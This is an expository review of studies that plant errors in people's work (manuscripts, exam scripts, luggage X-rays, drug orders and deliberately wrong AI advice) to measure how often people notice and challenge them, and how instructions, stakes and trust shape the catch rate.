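Asking people whether they have doubts may create those doubts. *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) reports two experiments that measured this effect, part of the line of research behind *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019). In the first experiment, by Clare and Levine, participants watched recorded interviews in which people talked about themselves. They wrote down their thoughts either before or after answering a standard question about whether the speaker was honest.

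Participants who wrote down their thoughts before answering the honesty question mentioned honesty or lying for 4% of the messages, compared with 24% for those who had already answered it. When Clare repeated the experiment with face-to-face interviews, the figures were under 1% and 8%. Speaking to someone in person seems to have made participants even less likely to doubt what they heard, although they also gave their answers aloud, which may have made them reluctant to voice suspicion.

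These percentages show how often people considered honesty, not how often they caught a lie, since someone who wondered whether a truthful speaker was lying would count too. The experiments therefore mainly concern looking, rather than noticing or objecting. They also show that one question about honesty can change people's answers to everything that follows, so researchers measuring spontaneous challenge have to leave such questions until the end.

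Clare then tested whether higher stakes make people more suspicious, the point on which the cost rule and truth-default theory disagree. 186 students watched a job interview. Some believed the candidate was applying for a place on an advisory board whose decisions would affect them. Others believed the job was a research assistantship that would hardly affect them. Clare also told some students that the candidate badly wanted the job and might be deceptive.

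The warning changed how much the students considered honesty, but the stakes made no detectable difference. This only weakly favours truth-default theory, because Clare thinks the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of the stakes. The students also had little to check the candidate's answers against, so someone weighing the effort of checking against its benefit might have seen no point in trying. Even the explicit warning had only a limited effect.

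### Effort, direction and expectation

An instruction to look for errors can make people try harder, direct them towards a particular kind of fault, or lead them to expect that something is wrong. Most experiments change more than one of these at once.

One example comes from research on phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails that look genuine. In *Phishing for the Truth* (Parsons, McCormac and colleagues, 2013), 117 people played someone managing an inbox of 50 emails. Only half were told that the study was about phishing. The informed participants handled the phishing emails better and took longer over their decisions. The extra time suggests that they made more effort, but they also knew what kind of fault to look for and had good reason to expect it.

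*The design of phishing studies* reports the same advantage from a role play that also had 117 participants, half of them informed, so it appears to describe the same experiment. *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?* describes a similar role play with a similar result. The three articles may report one finding rather than three independent ones.

The 2022 code review experiment comes closest to isolating direction, because all the developers got the same request to take the task seriously. The instruction about security still raised detection by 40 points or more. Some of this increase may have come from expectation, since a developer who reads that researchers are interested in security may guess that there is a flaw to find. But the uninstructed developers' own explanations suggest that direction also mattered, because many said they had been looking at the structure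 or readability of the code.

An instruction to look for one kind of error may draw attention away from others. In the 2021 experiment, the ordinary bug was visible to 76 developers in the first review, but nobody reported it in the second. A group given such a narrow instruction can therefore be used to measure capacity only for errors of that kind.

Expectation, by contrast, may only lower people's response threshold. Groh and colleagues showed the crude deepfake, with the neutral question, to some participants at the start of the experiment and to others at the end. Seeing it first, which reminded people that fakes exist, raised correct suspicions by 7.4 points, just short of statistical significance, and false suspicions by 6.3 points.

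*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) describes the same pattern in research on lying. Warnings make people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, and on average the gains and losses cancel out. Yet Parsons and colleagues found that their informed participants were better at telling phishing from real emails and were not more inclined overall to call emails fraudulent.

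The difference probably comes from the available evidence. A phishing email often contains something a careful reader can check, such as an odd sender address, whereas a stranger can learn little from a liar's manner. Levine himself expects deliberate thought to improve lie detection when people can compare what someone says with known facts. The wrong total in the analyst's briefing is more like the email, because she could check her suspicion with a quick sum.

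Expectation can also affect judgments long after the warning. People tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, point out that experiments on this effect often warn participants that some statements will be false, unlike most sources in daily life. They found that expecting falsehoods reduces the effect. Experiments that give this warning may therefore underestimate how much repetition increases belief in false statements when people are not warned.

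People do not seem to learn quickly from the material itself to expect errors. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues varied the share of fabricated speeches from 20% to 80% without telling the 1,006 participants. Accuracy in the group with many fakes was 5.8 points lower on fabricated speeches and 7.2 points higher on real ones, so these participants were slightly less inclined to answer "fake". They received no feedback until the end, and one possible explanation is that few people expect most of what they see to be fabricated. Telling people that the material contains errors may therefore affect their behaviour more than the number of errors does.

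The level of effort in a sample also depends on whom the researcher excludes. Lewis and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, and the code review experiments excluded some who had put little effort into the task. These exclusions suit a measure of capacity, but they are harder to justify in a measure of resilience, because carelessness is one reason errors get through. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) raises the same concern about security surveys. Excluding careless people from only one group would make the groups incomparable, so a researcher can instead report results with and without them.

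### From "review this" to "there is one error of this kind"

Researchers can arrange instructions in steps, each telling participants more about what to find. The table uses the analyst's briefing on the new bus route, which contains a wrong total. The examples in the last column match the steps only roughly.

| Instruction | What it adds | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a recommendation from this briefing." | Nothing about checking | The neutral question from Groh and colleagues |
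| "Review this briefing." | Judging the material becomes the task | First review in the 2021 code experiment |
| "Review it as seriously as possible." | Effort | Uninstructed group in the 2022 code experiment |
| "Review it seriously, with particular attention to the numbers." | Direction | Security instruction in the 2022 code experiment |
| "There is an error somewhere in the numbers." | Certainty that an error exists | Second review in the 2021 code experiment |
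| "Exactly one of the totals is wrong." | The kind of error and how many there are | The warning from Lewis and colleagues, which named the kind but gave only a minimum number |

The size of the checking gap depends on which two steps a study compares, so gaps from two studies are comparable only if their instructions are at similar steps. *Less is More* compares the third step with the fourth, so its gaps of 43 and 40 points leave out any gain from moving developers from using code to reviewing it seriously. A study that compared the first step with the fifth would probably find a larger gap for the same flaws.

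To separate the three effects, a researcher can give randomly chosen groups instructions that each differ from the last by one step. In an invented example, 30% of analysts catch the wrong total when writing a recommendation, 40% when reviewing the briefing, 45% when reviewing it as seriously as possible, 70% when told to watch the numbers, and 80% when they know that an error exists. Direction would then account for 25 of the 50 points between the first group and the last, and the appeal to take the task seriously for only five. The manager would do better to name the kind of error that matters than to ask everyone to be more careful. The order of the steps matters, though, because effort might have contributed more if the analysts had already known where to look.

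The most specific instruction is not necessarily the best one for measuring capacity. An analyst who is told "Exactly one of the totals is wrong" knows which few numbers to add up, so her result is weak evidence of whether she could find the error in a four-page briefing. Telling her the number of errors also gives her a reason to stop once she has found that many. In the 2021 code experiment, eight of the explanations from developers who never found the unchecked number were that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability they were looking for.

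Telling the instructed group to find all the errors in the briefing, without giving their number or kind, avoids both problems. The uninstructed group should get only an ordinary request to write the recommendation. If a researcher asks that group to review the briefing instead, she will measure how well people review, and she may overestimate how many errors the analyst would catch when she has until noon to write her page.

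## Errors hidden in ordinary work

The developers who missed the password in the log had volunteered for an experiment, so they knew a researcher would look at their work. That knowledge alone can change behaviour, as it did for the students whose output peaked while the experimenter watched. To find out what people catch on an ordinary day, some researchers have put errors into people's real jobs, or into convincing imitations of them. Most of these studies have no instructed group, so they cannot measure a checking gap.

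### Flawed papers sent to reviewers

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, it usually sends the manuscript to outside experts, who comment on its weaknesses and advise the editor whether to accept it. To test how well this works, an editor can put flaws into a manuscript and count how many the reviewers mention.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two. Smith, the BMJ's editor at the time, reported in the editorial *Peer review* (1997) that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

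Most of these reviewers knew they were taking part in a study, but one group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know. Another group worked under the same conditions but knew about the study, so comparing the two would show how much that knowledge changes a review. Godlee and colleagues found no significant differences among their groups. However, they gave a single average of 1.9 weaknesses for these two groups together, so the unaware reviewers may have found somewhat fewer.

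In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious manuscript about a migraine treatment, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who returned a review found about a third of the major errors on average. Two thirds of these reviewers did not point out that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, sent BMJ reviewers three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors, and told them that the papers were part of a study. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the 607 participants found an average of 2.58 major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. Reviewers who received a short training course after the first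 paper found about three major errors in the second, compared with 2.13 for those without training, but six months later the advantage was no longer clear.

These figures measure something between resilience and capacity, since a reviewer's job is to criticise but nobody told these reviewers to find every error. Their task was closer to "Review this briefing" than to "There is an error somewhere in the numbers."

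A few of Schroter's reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test paper came from a published article. Some concluded that it must be good, while others realised that someone had deliberately corrupted it and looked harder for errors. Participants who can trace a test paper to its source may therefore become less careful or more careful.

The share of errors found also understates how well reviewers protect a journal. Reviewers in the untrained group found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting it. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough fatal flaws to justify rejection. Since a rejection keeps all nine errors out of the journal, a researcher has to decide beforehand whether to count it as a challenge to every error or only to those the reviewer names. Putting one error in each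 document avoids the problem.

Errors in the same document may also affect each other's chances of detection. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested this with AI systems that reviewed papers containing four planted errors each. The systems detected an error 4.9 percentage points less often when the worst of the other three was blatant than when it was merely clear. The margin of error ran from 11.8 points less often to 1.2 points more often, so the difference may be due to chance. The comparison also could not show how often the systems would detect an error planted alone, because no paper had only one.

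The error counts in these trials leave out false challenges. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers with 100 planted errors, acknowledges the same weakness. Error-free test items are hard to obtain in peer review because a real manuscript usually has faults of its own, so a complaint about an unaltered passage may be justified.

### AI-written answers in real exams

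University examiners have a duty to report cheating, but they mainly expect to grade what they read, whereas peer reviewers expect to criticise it. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues tested how often examiners at the University of Reading would report answers written by AI (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024).

The researchers set up 33 fictitious students and submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to five online psychology exams. Real students submitted 1,134 scripts, so the planted scripts made up about 5% of the total. The university had approved the study as a quality check, and the markers were neither told about it nor asked for consent. The markers did know about ChatGPT, and their department had told them to look out for work that seemed too good to be true or cited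 sources that did not fit its claims.

Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts (6%). The researchers counted flags for any kind of poor practice, and only two of the four mentioned AI. With so few scripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. All four were among the 46 short-answer exam scripts and none were among the 17 essays, but at a 6% detection rate, markers would miss all 17 essays about a third of the time by chance.

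The markers may have been unable to recognise the AI-written scripts even if they were paying attention. OpenAI itself had withdrawn a detection tool that correctly identified only 26% of AI-written text. If markers who were told to look for AI would also have caught few scripts, the checking gap was small and a reminder would have achieved little. The researchers could have tested this by giving the same scripts to other markers and telling them that some came from GPT-4.

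Some markers may also have had suspicions that they did not report. A few ran exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with a suspicious script. Similar answers are weak grounds for accusing a student of cheating, so a marker who found them could reasonably decide not to report them.

Counting false challenges would also have been difficult. Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some real students had used AI, so a flag on a student's script could have been correct. A researcher who plants errors in live work often doesn't know which of the other items also contain errors.

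The 6% figure comes from one department in the first summer after ChatGPT appeared, and from text that the researchers submitted almost unedited, so it is not an estimate of what examiners catch now. The method is more useful today than the figure, because it measured behaviour in a real job, at a low base rate, among people who did not know they were being measured.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

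Scarfe and colleagues planted scripts once, but many airports plant false threats all the time. Security officers there search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and bombs, which hardly ever appear, so an officer could work for years without learning whether she would recognise one. Threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. Officers know the software does this, but not which bag will be next. When an officer responds, the software shows her that the threat was fictional and records whether she caught it.

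*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of projected threat images. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images for realism, about a third looked unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide one. Of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected inside a bag.

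An officer can catch a projected image because it looks artificial, without recognising the weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore expect the 88% to overestimate how many real threats officers would catch. They think the software is better for comparing officers, since those who catch more projected images also do better on a certification test.

The software also changes how officers search. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one bag in a million contains a real bomb and the software adds a fictional one to every 200th bag. Fictional bombs would then outnumber real ones by 5,000 to one, so an officer's sense of how often bombs appear would come almost entirely from the software.

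People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses increased fourfold when the share of bags containing a threat fell from 50% to 1%. This happens partly because people set a higher threshold for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets catch fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms.

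*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting extra targets helps people find the original ones. Students searched 250 displays for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. In one condition, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, and told the students after each of these whether they had found it. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Students found more of the original Ts in this condition, and false alarms stayed rare.

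In the next experiment, students had to look for both T and O. When every planted display contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at the items that resembled the letter planted most often, which may explain the difference. They did not inspect more items when there were planted targets.

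If this carries over from students and letters to people at work, regularly planting errors mostly teaches people to find the kinds of errors the tester plants. If a transport department put a wrong total into one AI draft each month, its analysts would soon add up every column, but they might be no more likely to notice an invented source. The catch rate for planted totals would rise, and the department could easily mistake that for better checking in general.

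It is less clear whether planting errors makes people more accurate or just more willing to object. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detection and false alarms.

Officers also have a personal reason to learn what the projected images of fictional threats look like. Under EU rules, many airports require further training for officers who fall below a minimum hit rate on these images, and those officers must pass a test before they can return to screening.

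The 88% is still useful to an airport that runs the software permanently, because the tests are part of the ordinary work there. It measures how well officers who expect regular tests find threats like those in the tests. It is much weaker evidence of how well they would do if the airport switched the software off.

### Undercover tests at the checkpoint

Undercover inspectors avoid the problem of artificial images by carrying physical objects, such as simulated explosives, through a checkpoint. The officers normally have no warning. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) conduct such tests.

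Official results are secret, and GAO, the US government's audit office, left them out of the public version of its 2019 report on the tests. The published figures come from leaks. According to The Verge Today, which cites ABC News, officers missed 67 of 70 objects in tests that became public in 2015. After later tests, a source told ABC News that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time, and that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook (2017), *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). The inspector general said in 2015 that the TSA's own tests had given similar results (Defense Daily, *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*), so the failures were probably not specific to one team of inspectors.

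Officers caught 88% of projected threats but perhaps 5% to 20% of undercover ones. Too much else differs between the two kinds of test for this gap to show the effect of expecting a test. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) says the tests the office reported in September 2015 were of body scanners, which look for objects under passengers' clothing. If the leaked figure of 67 out of 70 came from those tests, it is weak evidence about X-ray images of luggage, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners.

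An airport can also fail an undercover test before any officer has a chance to notice the object, because the scanner may not register it or the procedure may not require anyone to look. The inspectors choose hiding places that exploit weak points, so their success rate is useful for finding those weak points but is not a reliable estimate of how often an average smuggler would get through.

Such tests are also hard to keep secret. Defense Daily reported that during one round of undercover tests, a TSA e-mail warned field staff about testers with fake IDs, and that officials passed on a description of one of them. A researcher who plants errors in an office faces the same risk on a smaller scale, because the first analyst to find one may tell colleagues.

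### Noticing a wrong order and following it

When a person doesn't report a bomb or flag a script, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the person noticed anything. Some hospital experiments give better evidence, because the researchers talked to the participants immediately afterwards or watched them react to the error.

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues reported an experiment on 22 nurses during their normal shifts. A man calling himself a doctor telephoned each nurse, told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, and said he would sign the order later. The researchers had placed a bottle of the harmless, invented drug in the medicine cabinet, with a label that gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. The nurse had never met the caller, hospital rules prohibited such orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the approved list.

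Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, but an observer stopped them before they reached the patient. Afterwards, 11 of the 21 said they had noticed that the dose was too high, and the other 10 said they had not.

If the nurse who refused had also noticed the dose, 12 of the 22 nurses noticed it (55%), and one of those 12 objected (8%). Multiplying the two rates gives the overall refusal rate of 5%. Even if clearer labels had made every nurse notice the dose, only about two of the 22 would have refused, assuming they were still as reluctant to challenge a doctor.

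The calculation relies on what the nurses said after they learned that the order was a test. A nurse might claim to have noticed the error to seem observant, or deny it to avoid admitting that she had knowingly prepared an overdose. Even if only half of the 11 who said they noticed were telling the truth, more nurses noticed the error and went along with it than challenged it.

When Hofling and colleagues described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would not give the drug. Their answers show that they knew what the rules required, which is a form of capacity. But the answers were almost completely wrong as a forecast of what nurses would do on the telephone.

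Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with some changes and got a very different result. A caller using the name of a real doctor at the hospital ordered an excessive dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues, and only two of 18 were ready to give the dose as ordered.

Both samples are small, but chance cannot explain the difference. Allowing for sampling error, the share who complied was roughly 78% to 99% in the first experiment and 3% to 33% in the second. The cause is less clear. Familiarity with Valium would help nurses notice the overdose, while talking to a colleague could help them notice it or give them the confidence to object. Hospitals may also have changed in the 11 years between the experiments. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to change one condition at a time.

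Some experiments in anaesthesia test whether trainees will object to a senior doctor's mistake. A trainee treats a mannequin in a simulated operating theatre with a senior doctor who is secretly working for the researchers. The senior doctor makes a clear mistake, such as continuing with a failing procedure while the patient runs out of oxygen. If the trainee raises a mild doubt, the senior doctor dismisses it to see whether the trainee will persist.

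Trainees often speak up but don't say enough, so recording only whether they made a challenge would miss much of what happens. May Pian-Smith and colleagues graded challenges on a five-point scale in 2009, and later studies have used versions of it. The right-hand column of the table applies the scale to the analyst from the transport department, in a meeting where her manager has just quoted the wrong total.

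| Score | What the person does | What the analyst might say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says nothing | |
| 2 | Hints at a problem | "Depots are expensive this year." |
| 3 | States a concern or asks a question | "Is that total right?" |
| 4 | Does so repeatedly and starts a discussion | "I'm still not sure about that total. Can we go through it?" |
| 5 | States the concern plainly and asks for the other person's reasoning | "I make it 9.9 million, not 8.9. How did you get that figure?" |

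Some later versions add a sixth step, in which the trainee takes over from the senior. In the study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more clearly after a session on how to speak up. The session taught them how to phrase an objection rather than more about anaesthesia, so the improvement is further evidence that objecting to an error is a separate step from noticing it.

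A score of 2 is hard to classify in a measure of resilience. The analyst has noticed something and hinted at it, but the manager may not realise that she is questioning his figure, and the wrong total remains. Researchers designing a new study will need to decide in their scoring rules whether to count such a hint. Recording the grade at least lets them distinguish a department where people hint from one where people notice nothing.

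The trainees know that they are in a simulation and that someone is watching, so they may speak up more readily than they would in a real operation. But they may also speak up less readily, because nobody's life is at stake and those used to simulators may assume that the senior's odd behaviour is part of the exercise. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

### Realism, control and numbers

The designs differ in how much people knew and in how often each person had a chance to catch something.

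| Design | What people knew | What the researchers planted | Share caught | Chances per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ paper, 1998 | Most knew of a study | 8 weaknesses in one paper | 25% | 8 |
| BMJ training trial, 2004 | The papers were part of a study | 9 major errors in each of 3 papers | 29–33% | Up to 27 |
| University exams, 2023 | Nothing | AI scripts, 5% of the total | 6% | Depends on scripts marked |
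| Threat image projection | Fictional threats appear regularly | Images added to real bags | 88% at one airport | Many |
| US undercover tests | Normally nothing | Occasional hidden objects | Perhaps 5–20%, from leaks | Very few |
| Telephone order, 1966 | Nothing | One overdose order | 5% | 1 |
| Telephone order, 1977 | Nothing | One overdose order | 89% | 1 |
| Anaesthesia simulation | It was a simulation | One or a few mistakes by a senior | Graded by strength | Few |

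The exam study and the telephone orders are the most realistic, because people were doing their own jobs and had no reason to suspect a test. However, they gave the researchers less control. Each exam script went to one first marker, so nobody can tell whether a missed script was unusually convincing or its marker unusually trusting. The journals sent the same paper to hundreds of reviewers, so their results can show which errors most people catch or miss. For example, Schroter's reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers.

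The number of chances to catch an error matters most when judging individuals. A nurse's response to a single wrong order is weak evidence of what she would do next time. If a reviewer catches 30% of errors on average, their measured rate on a single paper with nine errors will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. For an officer with a true hit rate of 88%, it takes about 100 projected images to reduce the typical error in the measured rate to three points. These figures assume that each catch is independent of the others, which is optimistic when several errors are in the same paper.

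Giving each person more errors to catch also makes people more likely to discover the test, and later results then come from people who are looking for errors. The researcher with the bus briefing is studying the whole department, so she does better to give one or two errors to each of many analysts than twenty to each of a few.

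## Wrong answers planted in AI assistance

The analyst's briefing came from an AI system. A researcher who controls such a system's output can plant errors in the help that people receive as they work. She can also give one person a correct answer to a question and another person a wrong one, so that the correct answers serve as exactly matched clean items. This matching is hard to arrange with journal manuscripts or exam scripts.

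### Wrong alerts and suggestions in medicine

Medical researchers used this method before today's chatbots existed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one drug that would be harmful for that patient. For three patients, the system gave a correct alert about the harmful drug. For another three, it gave a false alert about a safe drug and none about the harmful one. For the remaining three, it gave no alerts. The researchers told the students when alerts were off and advised them to use the built-in drug reference to look for errors.

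Students missed the harmful drug in 8% of cases with correct alerts, 49% without alerts and 78% with incorrect alerts. They withheld the safe drug in 64% of cases with a false alert, compared with 7% without alerts. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no detectable difference.

The cases without alerts work somewhat like an instructed group, because the students knew that the software was not checking for them and had been advised to look for errors. They caught 51% of the harmful drugs in those cases and 22% when the alerts were wrong. Part of this 29-point difference may come from the false alert, since a student who had just dealt with one apparent error may have thought her search was over. The 22% also partly reflects prompting, because the researchers had told everyone that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them in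 the drug reference. Students still missed most of the harmful drugs in these cases, even though they could check the reference in the same window.

Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced doctors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

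The 60-point fall probably overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the correct ones may have helped. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own (an invented figure), the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points. Measuring the harm would require a group that read the same mammograms without suggestions.

In a smaller experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The readers could therefore find many of the cancers they missed with the AI. However, the researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors.

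These doctors may have trusted the machine no more than they would have trusted a colleague. In another experiment reviewed by Sánchez, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This points to a general readiness to accept advice, not to automation bias.

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's suggestions for three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had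 taken it.

### When people choose whether to ask

Alerts and suggested categories appear unprompted, but people usually choose when to consult a chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this choice in three experiments and a small online repeat of the first, with 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

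Participants could ask a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for help as often as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. People with the chatbot consulted it on 54% of the questions where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. After consulting it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

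The 31.5% accuracy of people with the chatbot includes questions on which they never opened it and so never saw the wrong answer. If they got 45.8% of those right, like the group without a chatbot, they must have got about 19% right after seeing wrong advice, a loss of 27 points. But people may ask the chatbot mainly when they are stuck, so many might have failed anyway. The 14-point drop from 45.8% to 31.5% across everyone who had the chatbot does not depend on who chose to ask, but it understates the effect on those who did.

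Solving a problem is often harder than checking an answer, so neither figure is a checking gap. Someone who can't work out the price of the ball can still test the answer of 10 cents, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. People told to find the chatbot's wrong answers might therefore have caught more than 46% of them.

Following the chatbot was also a reasonable policy. Although it was wrong half the time, people who had it answered about 51% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 46% for those who didn't. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had used it the same way, they would have answered about 67% correctly. By the cost rule, someone who expects a chatbot to be that reliable may have little reason to check it on a question with no consequences.

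People with the chatbot also rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall detectably when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

### Incentives, feedback and time pressure

In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, 450 people answered the same kind of questions online. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had answered correctly. Together, the incentives and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, and lowered the share of correct advice they rejected from 12% to 8%.

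In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while their response threshold rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.4. They became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply readier to object, probably because they did more of the work themselves. The chatbot was unavailable to everyone on one randomly chosen question. People with incentives and feedback answered that question correctly 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the others.

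Incentives and feedback raised accuracy both with and without the chatbot, but there is no sign that they reduced the loss from wrong advice. People who received them answered 46% of questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, 19 points below their accuracy without it. The other group answered 31% correctly when the chatbot was wrong and 42% without it, a shortfall of 12 points. Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the difference between the shortfalls may be due to chance.

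The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both. People also rarely get feedback within seconds in ordinary work. For example, nobody told the analyst that the total was wrong before she moved on to the next table.

In the second experiment, 485 people answered the questions, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each. The time limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%, but it barely changed how often people consulted the chatbot or how often they followed its wrong advice (72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it). But when Shaw and Nave combined the three experiments, people under time pressure were more likely to adopt a wrong answer than to correct it. The evidence that time pressure makes people more compliant is therefore mixed.

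The combined data also show why a researcher should not score only the final answer. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time and replaced it with the correct one 20% of the time. In the other 7% of cases, they rejected its answer but gave another wrong one, which still counts as a spontaneous challenge. With the time limit, these challenges became more common than successful corrections (14% against 6%).

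### An assistant that turns unreliable

People answered these puzzles wrongly more than half the time even without a chatbot, so some who accepted its errors probably could not have caught them. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) used an easier task. Its 917 participants answered factual questions about news videos, such as how many suspects in the 2025 Louvre robbery faced charges. Everyone could watch the videos, which lasted at most a few minutes. About two thirds could also question an AI assistant that had analysed the videos. The instructions let them use either source as much as they liked and did not mention that the assistant might be wrong.

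Participants answered three rounds of three questions. For some participants, the assistant gave mostly correct answers in the first two rounds and then, without notice, mostly wrong ones in the third. In that round, people answered 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones without watching the relevant part. Only about 20% of these answers were correct. Yet average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 throughout the study.

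People who watched the relevant part were only five to nine points less accurate than the group without an assistant. Watching was a choice, so these people may have been more careful to begin with. A safer comparison includes everyone, and for the longer videos the published figures then work out to roughly 75% correct without an assistant and 45% with the deceiving one.

Little of this loss came from people being unable to answer the questions. In the group without an assistant, people who watched the relevant part of a longer video answered 86% of the questions correctly. Most people in the group with the deceiving assistant could presumably have done the same, but many never watched that part.

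The researchers also recorded what people did before answering, so they could observe checking directly. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part before 7.9% of their answers when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceiving. With longer videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. Some wrong answers seem to have looked odd enough to prompt a check, as truth-default theory would predict.

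Among people whose assistant remained helpful, by contrast, the share of answers about longer videos that relied on the AI alone rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third. People may therefore catch an error planted early more often than the same error planted after a long run of correct answers.

### Checks that miss the defect

Watching the right part of a video will usually expose a wrong answer, but in more complex work people can check a great deal without looking at the part that contains the error. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and an AI coding agent to help with them. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, its code passed the check but contained a silent defect. The code had to pass the check before the programmers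 could hand it in, but the instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

One task was to calculate what club members owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error because the balance would not be zero.

The programmers made some effort to check the code beyond the compulsory test in 65 of 71 cases with a silent defect (92%). In 23 of these cases, the effort was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. The programmers tested a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 (39%).

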